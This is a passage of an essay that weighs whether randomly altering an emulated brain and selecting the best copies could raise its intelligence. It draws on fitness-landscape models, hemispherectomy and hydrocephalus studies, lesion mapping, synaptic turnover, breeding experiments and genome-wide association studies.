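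If changes have limited effects, the cost of complexity needn't rise steadily. Wang, Liao and Zhang (2010), in *Genomic patterns of pleiotropy and the evolution of complexity*, examined data on large numbers of mutant yeast, nematode worms and mice, and concluded that organisms of intermediate complexity could adapt fastest. Yıldırım and James (2026), in *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects*, compared the genomes of wild mice, fruit flies and yeast. The more complex species had adapted more slowly, as Orr's result predicts, though three species are a small sample. Within each genome, however, the rate of adaptation tended to be highest among genes under intermediate constraint. They also note that even a mutation with many effects can have a low effective dimension if those effects are correlated.

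This suggests that an experimenter could choose changes that affect many parts of the brain together. Evolution mostly works this way, since a mutation can alter every cell of a given type. The experimenter might vary 100 settings that each scale one property across the whole brain, and leave the individual connections alone. The search would have at most 100 dimensions and would progress quickly, but it could reach only brains that differ from the original only in these settings. If the full space had 10,000 dimensions and the 100 settings were no better than a random choice, even the best combination of them would close only about 0.5% of the distance to the best state. Reducing the number of dimensions therefore helps a great deal only if the experimenter knows which ones matter.

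### When performance does not vary smoothly

Fisher's model has a single peak, which an organism can always approach by small steps. Biologists also study "rugged" landscapes, which have many peaks separated by valleys. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review for cancer researchers, describes the NK model, a standard way to build such landscapes. In this model, an organism has N parts, and each part's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of K others. When K is zero, each part contributes independently and there is one peak. As K rises, a change that helps in one setting is more likely to harm in another. The number of local peaks grows exponentially with N, and a search that accepts only improvements stops sooner, on a peak that may be far from the highest.

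In the extreme case, which biologists call the "House of Cards" model, every part depends on every other, so altering one part gives the organism a random new fitness unrelated to the old one. If brains were like that, a copy with one altered connection would differ from the original in ability as much as a stranger does, and selection would amount to choosing among random minds. Brains clearly aren't like that for small changes, because learning something alters a person's neural connections but leaves their abilities much the same the next day. Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, in which a change to one part causes faults elsewhere. This implies a fitness landscape somewhere between the House of Cards and a smooth one. Everyday learning is some evidence that small changes to a brain usually have small effects, but not that a series of small improvements leads far beyond the human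 range.

Kaznatcheev argues in *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* that, even without valleys, interactions between genes can make a local peak computationally hard to reach on some landscapes. A population could keep improving for an impractically long time without getting there. For emulations, this would be a less serious obstacle than getting stuck, because an owner who wanted more intelligence would benefit from every improvement and wouldn't need to reach the peak.

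A rugged landscape can also arise from a fixed list of changes. Hwang and colleagues took Fisher's smooth model, drew a set of L random mutations, and considered every possible combination of them. The average number of local peaks among the combinations grew exponentially with L, although the underlying space has only one peak. This happens because two changes that each help on their own can overshoot the optimum together. An employer who added Hanson's thousand tweaks one at a time, keeping each that helped, could therefore reach a combination that no single addition or removal would improve, even though a much better combination existed. An experimenter who could always draw new random changes would not get stuck in this way, at least in Fisher's model, because some sufficiently small change would always help.

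### Whether robustness helps a system to improve

Biologists have disagreed about whether robustness helps or slows adaptation, though the critics count the brain's robustness in their favour. *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (Draghi, Parsons and colleagues, 2010) presents a general model in which robustness can do either, depending on population size and other factors.

In the model, many different genotypes produce the same well-adapted organism, and robustness is the probability that a mutation turns one of these genotypes into another. Mutations that produce any other kind of organism are lethal or very harmful until the environment changes and a new kind becomes the best. *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms* explains that if a single mutation could turn any genotype into any kind of organism, robustness would slow adaptation,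 since more mutations would do nothing. But when a single mutation can turn each genotype into only some of these kinds, robustness can help, because the population gradually spreads across many equivalent genotypes, and some of these may be one mutation away from the new best form. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* describes the same trade-off over time. Robustness at first hides mutations from selection, but it also lets a population accumulate variants that would otherwise have been very harmful, and some of them may later prove useful.

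An owner who restarted every round from the single best emulation would lose most of this benefit, because each new batch would begin without the variety built up in earlier rounds. To gain from robustness, the owner would have to maintain many differently altered copies with similar scores and keep altering all of them. That is possible, but slower and more expensive than the procedure the critics usually describe.

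Robustness could also make selection harder. If a mind's performance hardly falls when its brain moves away from the best state, it will also hardly improve when its brain moves closer, so tests would have to detect smaller differences. The brain's robustness also does not imply that it evolved to be easy to improve. *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability* sets out the hypothesis that robustness to mutation is a by-product of mechanisms that let organisms cope with a changing environment and also happen to compensate for many mutations. Organisms may also have become robust because their chemistry is noisy. A brain has to work through fever, hunger and the random misfiring of its cells, which would be enough to explain why it tolerates small disturbances.

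### The Algernon argument

How easily a brain can improve also depends on how far it is from the best state, and Hanson's defenders can argue that natural selection has already brought it close. If a simple change made people cleverer without drawbacks, mutations would probably have produced it long ago, and its carriers would have left more descendants. The changes that remain should therefore be harmful, have drawbacks, or be hard for evolution to reach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, called this "Algernon's Law" after Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation briefly makes a mouse and then a man brilliant.

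JanBrauner's *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak* (2019) offers two counterexamples, iodine supplements and coffee, but neither weakens the argument much. Iodine supplements correct a shortage of an element the body can't make, so no mutation could have supplied it. Coffee keeps people awake, but sleep has its own functions, and reducing it may cause harm that appears later.

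Drugs that improve concentration fit the argument better. Scientific American's *Ritalin and Other Cognitive-Enhancing Drugs Probably Won't Make You Smarter* discusses a paper by the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig, who argue that attention involves trade-offs. These drugs mostly help people who have trouble paying attention. People with average or better attention may fixate on whatever is in front of them. For example, a student who gets up from a textbook for a glass of water may spend the next two days repairing the kitchen plumbing.

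Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) give the argument its most careful treatment in *The Wisdom of Nature*, where they turn it into a question to ask about any proposed improvement: "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They accept three kinds of answer. The trade-offs may have changed since the brain evolved, people may want something different from what natural selection favoured, or evolution may have been unable to produce the change. They stress that a good answer removes only one reason to expect failure, and that the improvement could still fail for other reasons.

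In Fisher's model, the Algernon argument implies that the brain is near the best state, so d is small and helpful changes are rare. If the goal or the costs change, as in the answers above, the best state moves, and the brain may suddenly be far from it. In the earlier example, with 10,000 dimensions and changes of size 0.1, increasing d from 1 to 10 raises the chance that a change helps from 3 in 10 million to about 31%.

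### Changed trade-offs

Bostrom and Sandberg's main example of a changed trade-off is the one that limited the brain's size and activity. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. For most of human history food was often scarce, so a larger or more active brain was an advantage only if its benefits made up for the extra calories it used. The mother's birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head. Babies could have been born with smaller heads and grown more after birth, but a longer childhood was dangerous.

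Skull size, the birth canal and the need for food don't limit an emulated brain, but its owner has to pay for hardware, and that cost would matter a great deal in Hanson's competitive economy. If a brain with 10% more neurons cost 10% more to run, the owner would want it only if it did at least 10% more work. That is still a much easier condition to meet than the one our ancestors faced, in which a clever child might starve. Some costs might disappear. In an emulation that recalculates every neuron at each step, a busy neuron costs no more to run than a silent one, so the owner could raise the brain's activity without paying more, as long as the extra activity was useful and didn't cause something like a seizure.

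Most of these opportunities come from making the brain larger or more active. Small random changes to the strengths of existing connections add no neurons and would rarely happen to take advantage of an emulation's freedom from the need for food. The changed trade-offs are therefore a better reason to expect gains from deliberate changes than from random ones.

Trade-offs in how a mind handles information would remain after emulation. A mind that concentrates on one thing will notice less of everything else, however much electricity it has. But an owner could run two copies, one that concentrates and one that notices more, instead of settling on a single compromise. This would make a team of emulations more capable, even if neither member were more intelligent than the original.

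### Different goals

Natural selection favoured traits that led to more surviving descendants, whereas an employer would select emulations for good work. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to about five or ten, and that nobody needed to read before writing was invented. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the chapter, suggests that relatively minor changes to the brain might greatly improve formal mathematics and literacy, because there has been little selection for those abilities. Such changes might be worth making even if they left less of the cortex for smell, navigation or detecting movement. An emulation that spent its life proving theorems could give up more of these abilities than a person could.

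The case is weaker for general intelligence. Solving unfamiliar problems probably helped our ancestors survive, so natural selection favored some of what an employer wants, and easy improvements are less likely to remain. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that if an improvement is possible only because natural selection favored something other than what we want, it must have some effect that would have reduced the number of descendants. Anyone who can't identify that effect should suspect that they have missed something, possibly a serious side effect. A blind search finds changes that raise a score without revealing why they didn't evolve, so the people using it usually couldn't identify the effect.

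### Changes that evolution could not reach

Evolution also can't build with materials that living cells can't make, such as silicon chips, and it can get stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes things worse. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the human appendix, which causes dangerous infections. Losing it might have been an advantage, but a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so there may have been no gradual way to get rid of it. An engineer could get past such a point by planning several changes together. Unless the owner deliberately kept some worse copies and went on altering them, selection among altered emulations would also accept only changes that help immediately, so it would often get stuck in the same places.

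Evolution is also slow. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation which raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. Modern humans have existed for roughly that long, and many small improvements may therefore still be spreading. The owner of an emulation, by contrast, could give an improvement to every copy in the next round.

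Natural selection can't remove every slightly harmful mutation from a small population, an effect that Tenaillon and colleagues used to measure the complexity of viruses. Yıldırım and James explain that complex organisms with small populations should therefore be farther from their best state, and that more of their new mutations should be helpful. They cite an earlier study that found a higher proportion of beneficial mutations in humans than in mice or fruit flies. This is evidence against humans being close to a peak, although it concerns the whole body and not intelligence in particular. An emulation's owner would also find it difficult to exploit, because the harmful mutations had their effect while the brain was growing. Correcting the genes afterwards would not regrow the brain, so the owner would have to find changes to the adult brain with the same effect as correcting the genes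 before it grew.

Evolution works through genes, which cannot set the strength of each connection in an adult brain. The Algernon argument therefore applies fully to changes in the rules of learning, which mutations have been altering for hundreds of millions of years, but not directly to random changes in individual connections. Learning already improves those connections throughout life, however, and it has a great advantage over random change because experience guides it. An owner who changed connections at random would have to show that the winning copy had gained something the original could not have learned more easily by studying, and that the changes had not erased some of what it already knew.

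## What damaged and unusual brains show

Hanson's critics point to people who lead ordinary lives after losing a whole hemisphere of the brain. Doctors tested many of these patients before and after the loss, so we can see roughly how much it impaired them. Their scores are harder to apply to emulations, because removing part of a brain is very different from slightly changing all its connections.

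### Life with one hemisphere

Surgeons perform a hemispherectomy to stop severe epilepsy that drugs can't control. They either remove one half of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, or, more often today, leave much of it in place and cut its connections to the rest. Most patients are children. Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues (2004), in *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children*, followed up patients of Johns Hopkins Hospital an average of 5.4 years after surgery. For 53 of them, they had IQ or equivalent developmental scores from both before and after the operation:

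| Cause of the epilepsy | Children | Mean score before | Mean score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen syndrome (a progressive inflammation of one hemisphere) | 31 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| Cortical dysplasia (cortex that formed abnormally before birth) | 15 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| Strokes and malformed blood vessels | 7 | 72.7 | 78.7 |

Across all 53 children, the average score fell by about two points. Scores changed by less than 15 points in 34 children, fell by at least 15 in 11 and rose by at least 15 in eight. In *Pediatric hemispherectomy outcome*, Shurtleff, Roberts and colleagues (2021) found much the same in Seattle, where five of 66 children improved, 50 stayed stable and 11 declined.

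The operation therefore seems to lower these children's scores very little, but most of them already had low scores before it. *Determinants of intellectual and developmental outcomes in a multicenter pediatric hemispherotomy cohort* (Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues, 2025) classified 296 children by their scores after surgery. Only 11% scored above 85, compared with about 84% of the general population, and 51% scored below 55, compared with about one person in 740. The researchers could not compare these scores with earlier ones, so the figures reflect the combined effect of the disease, the seizures and the surgery.

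Scores change so little partly because the lost hemisphere was already working badly. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *Ninety percent of your brain is (not) useless*, cites a study of tissue from 37 of these operations. Pathologists found significant abnormalities in all but two cases, and scans of both those patients showed signs of an old stroke. Seizures had also disrupted the children's learning, and some functions had probably moved to the healthier side before surgery. A healthy person would probably lose much more from the removal of a hemisphere than these children's before-and-after scores suggest.

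A diseased hemisphere can impair a patient more than a missing one. *Discrepancy Between Cerebral Structure and Cognitive Functioning* (Nahm, Rousseau and Greyson, 2017) reports that physicians noticed decades ago that patients improved more when surgeons removed the entire hemisphere than when they removed only part of the damaged area, even if the rest looked normal. Losing a region apparently does less harm than keeping one that sends disruptive signals. Randomly altering an emulation's connections would mostly create disruptive regions, which still fire but do so incorrectly. A patient's ability to cope without a hemisphere is therefore weak evidence that an emulation could cope with a randomly altered one.

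The patients also had time to recover. Hawks describes a study of six children, aged seven to 14, who lost the left hemisphere, which normally handles language. They soon got better at telling speech sounds apart, but their other language abilities stayed severely impaired for at least six months. Within a year they understood speech at least as well as they had before surgery, though they still spoke mostly in single words. A test in the first hour would have missed nearly all the recovery. The owner of an altered emulation could give it 5.4 years to recover, the average for Pulsifer and colleagues' patients, and a kilo-em would live through them in about two days. But the owner would have to pay to run every tested copy for 5.4 subjective years instead of one subjective hour.

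Children's brains also reorganise as they grow, whereas most emulations would be copies of adults. Adults can recover too, at least occasionally. Patrick Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a high-functioning middle-aged man whose surgeons had disconnected one hemisphere six years earlier, after a massive stroke. We can't infer from one patient how common such recoveries are.

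Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere*, scanned six high-functioning adults who had lost a hemisphere between the ages of three months and 11 years. The scans showed which regions' activity rose and fell together while each person rested. In healthy people, this method reveals a standard set of networks, most of which extend across both hemispheres. The six patients had the same networks in their remaining hemisphere, and the links within each network were about as strong as in healthy people. Links between different networks were unusually strong, and in four of the six patients they were stronger than in 95% of a comparison group of 1,482 people.

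Kliemann and colleagues suggest that the stronger links between networks may be how the brain reorganises after the operation. A later study, *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere*, makes this less certain because it also found stronger links in hemispheres that surgeons had disconnected and left in the skull, which could not have been helping the patients think. Both studies found that the networks largely survive. The brain seems to cope with losing a hemisphere by keeping its usual organisation, so these patients are not examples of minds that work well with a new one.

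All six adults scored higher on verbal tests (about 106 on average) than on perceptual ones (about 85). Shurtleff and colleagues also found that when a child's verbal and visual-spatial scores differed clearly, the verbal score was almost always higher, whichever hemisphere the child had lost. Language may take over tissue that would otherwise have served spatial skills. Part of the gap may also arise because hemispherectomy weakens one hand and some perceptual tests involve arranging blocks within a time limit. An employer who gave these adults only a verbal test would conclude that losing half the cerebrum had not impaired them.

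### Intelligence with little brain tissue

Hydrocephalus is a build-up of fluid in the brain's inner cavities, the ventricles, which presses the surrounding tissue against the skull. *Brain of a white-collar worker* (Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier, 2007) describes a married French civil servant of 44, with two children, who came to hospital with a slightly weak left leg. As a baby he had received a shunt, a tube that drains the fluid. A scan showed that his ventricles were severely enlarged, and Feuillet told New Scientist that the brain looked at least 50 to 75% smaller than normal, though nobody had measured its volume. The man's IQ was 75, with a verbal score of 84 and a performance score of 70.

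This case is good evidence that someone can hold a job and raise a family with a very abnormal brain. The abnormality may still have lowered his intelligence, since only about one person in 20 scores below 75. Nobody knows what he would have scored without hydrocephalus.

Claims of high intelligence with almost no brain go back to the British paediatrician John Lorber. In *Is Your Brain Really Necessary?*, Lewin (1980) reported Lorber's account of a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics who had "virtually no brain". According to Lorber, a scan showed a layer of tissue about a millimetre thick instead of the normal 4.5 centimetres. Lewin also reported that fluid filled 95% of the skull in nearly a tenth of Lorber's patients, and that half of this group had IQs above 100.

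Hawks doubts most of this. Scanners of the 1970s could barely resolve a millimetre, and Hawks has never seen a hydrocephalic brain with a uniformly thin cortex. A healthy cortex is only about two millimetres thick, and hydrocephalus mainly reduces the white matter beneath it, the bundles of fibres that connect distant regions. Pressure can also squeeze tissue into a smaller space without destroying its cells. Lorber's figure would mean the worst-affected patients did as well as the general population, since half of all people score above 100, but Lewin wrote that many of these patients were severely disabled.

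In *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, the essayist Gwern calls the story of the student unverifiable and says that Lorber seems to have published nothing further on these patients. But Nahm and colleagues, who stress how puzzling such cases are, cite two later publications. In 1983 Lorber gave the student's IQ as 130 and counted only 16 of 687 patients, about 2%, in the most extreme group. A year later Lorber and a colleague estimated the student's brain volume at 56% of normal, and noted that the hemispheres had probably shrunk by more than the brain as a whole. The case is still remarkable, but this estimate is very different from the claim that the student had virtually no brain.

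Supporters of Lorber's claims have also cited a 2012 paper reporting another patient with severe hydrocephalus and normal intelligence, but the journal retracted it because it seemed to describe Feuillet's civil servant again. Results from larger groups of patients look less surprising. *Processing Speed and Time since Diagnosis Predict Adaptive Functioning Measured with WeeFIM*, a study of children who had survived brain tumours, notes that children with hydrocephalus do worse on intelligence tests than both healthy children and children with the same underlying disease but no hydrocephalus.

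Doctors publish individual cases because they are surprising, so we can't tell from them how often people do well with so little brain tissue. Hawks compares relying on them to studying only the uninjured survivors of high-speed car crashes. But people who function well with unusual brains may also be more common than the medical literature suggests, because they have no reason to get a scan. Nahm and colleagues describe a 36-year-old security worker with almost no left hemisphere, which doctors discovered only because they were investigating his headaches.

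There is also a limit to what the brain can lose. Children with a rare condition called hydranencephaly are born with only scraps of tissue from both hemispheres. Nahm and colleagues report that consciousness in these patients is severely impaired and often barely recognisable.

### Where damage lowers intelligence

Smaller injuries can show which parts of the brain intelligence depends on most. Researchers trace each patient's damage onto a standard map of the brain. For each point on the map, they test whether patients with damage there score lower than patients with damage elsewhere, often adjusting for the total size of the injury. If those patients do score lower, the tested ability probably depends on that location or something near it. This is stronger evidence than a scan of a healthy brain during a task, because a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it.

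*Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026) studied 473 people who had suffered brain damage as adults, and calculated *g* from up to 23 tests of language, memory, speed and visual skills. After allowing for the size of the injury, it linked low *g* to damage around where the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, and in the white matter of the left hemisphere. Damage to white matter can disconnect intact regions, so a small injury there could have wide effects.

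Other studies have linked intelligence to different parts of the brain. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gläscher and colleagues (2010) linked *g* to the left frontal pole, at the very front of the brain. Cipolotti and colleagues tested 227 patients and 165 healthy people on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker picks the missing piece of a visual pattern. Patients with damage to the frontal lobes did worse than healthy people, and those with damage on the right did worst. The 81 patients with damage elsewhere were indistinguishable from the healthy group.

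Much of this disagreement may come from the tests and the choice of patients. Many of the tests that Sozer and colleagues used are verbal, and language usually depends on the left hemisphere. Cipolotti and colleagues used visual puzzles and left out patients with serious language problems, which would have excluded many people with left-hemisphere damage. The regions that matter for "intelligence" therefore depend partly on the test, and the same would be true if an employer used a test to choose which emulations to copy.

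The maps all show that the harm from an injury depends greatly on its location. This weakens the analogy between injured people and altered emulations. A stroke that misses the critical regions may leave a person's reasoning intact, but small random changes to every connection would always affect those regions. An experimenter could protect them by changing only the rest of the brain. But if damage to a region doesn't lower a test score, changing that region may not raise the score much either.

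The maps are also far too coarse to guide changes to individual connections. Sozer and colleagues divided the brain into cubes three millimetres across. At the density of the human tissue sample described earlier, each cube would contain about 400,000 cells.

The average IQ loss from a brain injury is hard to estimate because few people take an intelligence test before they are hurt. Soldiers are an exception. Cipolotti and colleagues cite a study of veterans with head wounds, in which scores on the US Army's classification test fell among those wounded towards the back of the left side. For childhood bleeding in the brain, *Cognitive Outcomes in Pediatric Arteriovenous Malformation with Cerebral Hemorrhage* (2026) reports a mean IQ of 82.1 among 20 patients, eight of whom had returned to their previous path through school. That is about 18 points below the general average, but without earlier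 scores nobody can say how much of the gap the bleeding caused.

### The brain's own random changes

The closest natural counterpart to the critics' proposal is the constant turnover of synapses in every healthy brain. With a two-photon microscope, researchers can follow synaptic spines, the tiny knobs on which many synapses sit, in a living animal for weeks or months. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* (Trettenbrein, 2016) discusses two such studies of animals learning a new movement. The animals grew new spines as they learned, as the researchers had expected. But spines also appeared and vanished when the animals were learning nothing, and so quickly that the ones formed during learning would eventually disappear. Most of the proteins in synapses are also short-lived, with half-lives of two to five days, according to the review *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of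 long-term memory storage?* (2019).

Animals nevertheless keep their skills and memories. Neuroscientists have found a similar pattern, called representational drift, in the activity of neurons. The particular cells that respond to a familiar place or task change over days or weeks, while the animal's behaviour stays much the same.

Trettenbrein concludes that memories probably aren't stored in synapses. Langille and Brown reply in *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* (2018) that networks of modified synapses can explain memory and its loss in disease. If Trettenbrein is right, an emulation would have to model whatever stores memories inside the cell, and changing connection strengths would alter less of the mind than the critics assume.

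Computer models suggest how memories could survive as synapses change. In *Stable memory with unstable synapses* (2019), a simulated network learned two patterns, and its connections then fluctuated while other processes kept its overall activity in balance. The network could still complete a learned pattern from part of it, while an unfamiliar pattern had little effect. Another simulation, *Homeostatic Plasticity Achieved by Incorporation of Random Fluctuations and Soft-Bounded Hebbian Plasticity* (2016), found that the network's own activity helped protect its strong connections from random fluctuations. The fluctuations hardly disturbed these connections while the neurons stayed active, but the disturbance was no longer negligible when the neurons fell silent.

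Synaptic turnover is much better evidence of robustness than hemispherectomy, because it involves many small changes spread through a healthy brain, and the animal continues to function throughout. An emulation that reproduces the same stabilising processes should tolerate random changes of a similar size and kind. It might not tolerate larger changes, or changes that affect strong connections as much as weak ones.

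But if normal turnover has no visible effect on behaviour, an intelligence test probably wouldn't detect random changes of that size either. The experimenter would have to make larger changes, and so lose some of the safety that turnover seems to imply. If a winning copy's advantage depended on the exact strengths of certain connections, turnover could also gradually erase it unless learning happened to maintain it. The owner of an hour-long spur could reload the saved version for each task, but an emulation that worked for years would have to keep the improvement while its synapses changed.

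### Whether a disturbance can make a brain better

None of the evidence so far shows that random changes can raise intelligence. The clearest gains after a drastic change to the brain come from epilepsy surgery. *IQ changes after pediatric epilepsy surgery*, a review of studies covering 2,593 children and many kinds of operation, reported individual results for full-scale IQ in 327 of them. Scores rose in 207 and fell in 107. A 2024 study, *Long-term neuropsychological trajectories in children with epilepsy*, found no average change. Even if the gains are real, the most likely explanation is that the surgeons removed the source of the seizures. This corrects a fault, as iodine does for someone who lacks it, and a healthy scanned brain would not have that fault.

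Doctors have occasionally described people with striking skills after a brain injury or operation. Nahm and colleagues mention a patient who was brilliant at calendar calculation (naming the day of the week for any date) several years after surgeons removed his left hemisphere. This shows that a single hemisphere can support the skill, but not that the operation produced it, since he might have acquired it through practice or had some talent for it beforehand. No case described here meets the standard for establishing a gain, which would require the same test before and after the injury, and a test of general ability to show whether the patient had improved at anything else.

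Gwern argues statistically against the idea that hydrocephalus can raise intelligence. Even a small increase in a group's average score, or in the spread of its scores, would greatly increase the number of members with very high scores. If the idea were right, people with hydrocephalus should therefore be conspicuously common among eminent scientists. Gwern knows of no such excess, but the evidence is little more than the scarcity of notable people with the condition on Wikipedia.

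This lack of improvement doesn't refute the critics, because injuries and operations are enormous changes, and Fisher's geometric model implies that such changes almost never help. A patient also undergoes only one such change, whereas an experimenter could discard thousands of failures and build on a rare success.

The clinical record is also too small to contain the kind of improvement the critics need. Selection could succeed even if only one disturbance in 10,000 raised intelligence, but a group of 2,593 patients would probably include no such case. Even if one of those patients gained a few points, doctors could not recognise the improvement, because the scores of 19 of the 53 children in Pulsifer and colleagues' study rose or fell by at least 15 points.

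## What genetics and breeding experiments show about selecting for intelligence

Breeders have changed animals' learning abilities within a few generations, without knowing how the animals' brains worked. Selective breeding is the closest precedent for what Hanson's critics propose, because it involves healthy brains and repeated rounds of selection. But breeders rely on existing genetic differences in a population, and each new animal grows a new brain from its genes, whereas the owner of an emulation starts with a single, fully grown brain.

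### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict how much a trait will change in one generation with a simple formula:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents are above their population's average. R, the response, is how far their offspring are above it. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences, counting only the effects that parents reliably pass on. A parent's ability may also come partly from a lucky combination of genes, but h² excludes this effect because reproduction breaks up such combinations.

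Studies of twins and siblings put the heritability of general intelligence at about 0.6 to 0.8 (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026, *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*). Suppose the heritability is 0.6 and a group of couples has an average IQ of 130, in a population that averages 100. The parents are 30 points above the population average (S), so their children should be 0.6 × 30 = 18 points above it (R), with an average IQ of 118. The parents' other 12 points came from influences that genes don't transmit, such as upbringing and luck.

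If someone kept choosing parents 30 points above each new average, the equation would give an average of 136 after two generations and 280 after ten. An IQ of 280 has no clear meaning, and the equation is unreliable that far ahead because selection uses up the genetic differences it depends on. Once every member of a population has the helpful version of a gene, that gene no longer contributes to heritability. When no genetic differences remain, h² is zero, and so is the response, however strict the selection.

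### Guppies with larger brains

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred guppies, which are small tropical fish, for brain size relative to body size. They couldn't weigh a guppy's brain without killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two broods before dissecting the parents. According to *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, they started with three groups of 75 pairs. From each group, they founded one line with the offspring of the quarter of pairs with the largest brains and another with the offspring of the quarter with the smallest. They then kept selecting in the same direction within each line.

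*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9% in relative brain size after two generations. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports a difference of 13.6% in the fourth generation. All three pairs of lines responded quickly and in the same way, which suggests that selection acted on genetic differences already present in the fish rather than on new mutations.

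The larger brains seemed to help with learning. The researchers trained females by putting food next to a card with either two or four symbols, then showed them the cards without food and recorded which one they swam to first. The large-brained females chose correctly more often. *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) later found that large-brained males were quicker to learn the way through a maze to a female. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring.

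The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned the test with the cards, arguing, for example, that fish with larger brains might need more food and so get more practice at finding it. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that all the fish had eaten every day, and that a separate test had found no significant difference in how readily the two kinds of fish fed. But the advantage doesn't appear in every test. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports an experiment in which females learned which of two colours led to a reward, and the researchers then reversed the rule ten times. The large-brained fish were no better at finding an efficient strategy.

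These experiments compared large-brained fish with small-brained ones. Some of the gap may therefore have come from making the small-brained fish worse, and we can't tell how far the large-brained fish surpassed ordinary guppies. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello said she was wary of applying the conclusion beyond guppies and wanted to see similar work in mammals such as mice.

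Neither drawback would matter to an emulation, so this is another example of the changed trade-offs that Bostrom and Sandberg describe. But the guppies' larger brains developed as the fish grew, and an owner would need some other way to add working tissue to an emulation of an adult brain.

### Maze-bright rats

The best-known attempt to breed directly for learning began in the 1920s at Berkeley, where the psychologist Robert Tryon tested 142 rats in a maze with 17 blind alleys. As Tryon (1942) explains in *Individual Differences*, each rat ran the maze 19 times for food, and its score was the total number of wrong turns. Tryon mated the rats that made the fewest wrong turns with one another, did the same with those that made the most, and repeated this in each generation.

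The first generation of offspring showed little difference. By about the seventh, the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" lines hardly overlapped in maze performance, according to *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, an overview of the research. A later experiment by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested that rats do slightly better when the students testing them expect them to be bright. Such expectations can't explain Tryon's result, because his maze was automated and nobody handled the rats during a test.

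Tryon thought that many genes each have a small effect on maze learning, and that selection had gradually collected the helpful versions in one line and the unhelpful versions in the other. The gap between the lines then persisted as breeding continued. Tryon took this as a sign that each line was becoming genetically uniform, which would leave little genetic variation for selection to act on.

Tryon concluded that the bright rats had formed a general sense of the maze's directions and distances, not just learned a series of sights or movements. When he turned off the lights after training, the rats kept almost exactly the same ranking, and removing a section of the maze also made little difference.

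Tryon's "maze-bright" rats weren't better at learning in general. Markowitz and Sorrells (1969), in *Performance of "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" rats on an automated visual discrimination task*, tested 25 descendants of Tryon's rats. Each rat had to choose between a lit and a dark compartment to avoid a shock, and the correct choice switched each time the rat mastered it. The "dull" rats averaged 93 trials and 37 errors, while the "bright" rats averaged 119 trials and 51 errors. Markowitz and Becker (1969), in *Superiority of "maze-dull" animals on visual tasks in an automated maze*, found that the "dull" rats also did better when rewarded with food. After some 60,000 trials with 100 animals, they recommended dropping the labels "bright" and "dull".

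Selecting emulations on one test carries the same risk. Breeding people for one ability would probably raise several, because of *g*, but *g* comes from how people naturally differ. Random changes to a brain's connections might not raise abilities together, so a copy that got better at visual puzzles could easily be worse at language.

The bright rats' advantage also depended on how they grew up. Cooper and Zubek (1958) raised bright and dull rats in different conditions. In normal conditions, the bright rats averaged 117 errors and the dull ones 164. In bare surroundings, both groups averaged about 170. In enriched surroundings, the dull rats caught up with the bright ones. The selected genes apparently affected how the rats responded to their early experience. The owner of an adult emulation can't change the early experience it has already had.

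### What genome studies have found in people

Nobody has bred people for intelligence, but researchers can look for the genetic differences that a breeder would use. A genome-wide association study of intelligence compares many people's DNA at millions of places where a single letter commonly varies, and tests whether people with one version of the letter score higher on intelligence tests on average. The largest such study so far, by Van den Berg and colleagues, covered 490,700 people and found 620 variants independently linked to test scores.

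Many of those people had never taken a test. About 283,000 participants in UK Biobank, a health research project, had answered 13 or 14 reasoning questions at least once. For the rest, van den Berg and colleagues estimated a score from 82 other pieces of information about each person. When they hid some real scores and estimated them the same way, the estimates correlated 0.46 with the real scores. The estimated scores let them detect many more variants, but some of those variants may affect education or income through something other than intelligence.

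Each variant has a tiny effect. Even the largest account for less than 0.05% of the differences in intelligence between people, according to *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores*. If the two versions of a DNA letter are equally common, 0.05% corresponds to about half an IQ point for each copy of the helpful version.

All the common variants together, including the thousands that nobody has identified, account for about 16% of the variation in the combined scores, and 22% among people who took the test. These figures are far below the 60 to 80% from twin studies, partly because the test is short, so people who take it twice get scores that correlate only about 0.6. Correcting for this raises the 22% to about 37%. Rare variants, which this method mostly misses, could explain some of the remaining gap, and twin studies may also overestimate heritability.

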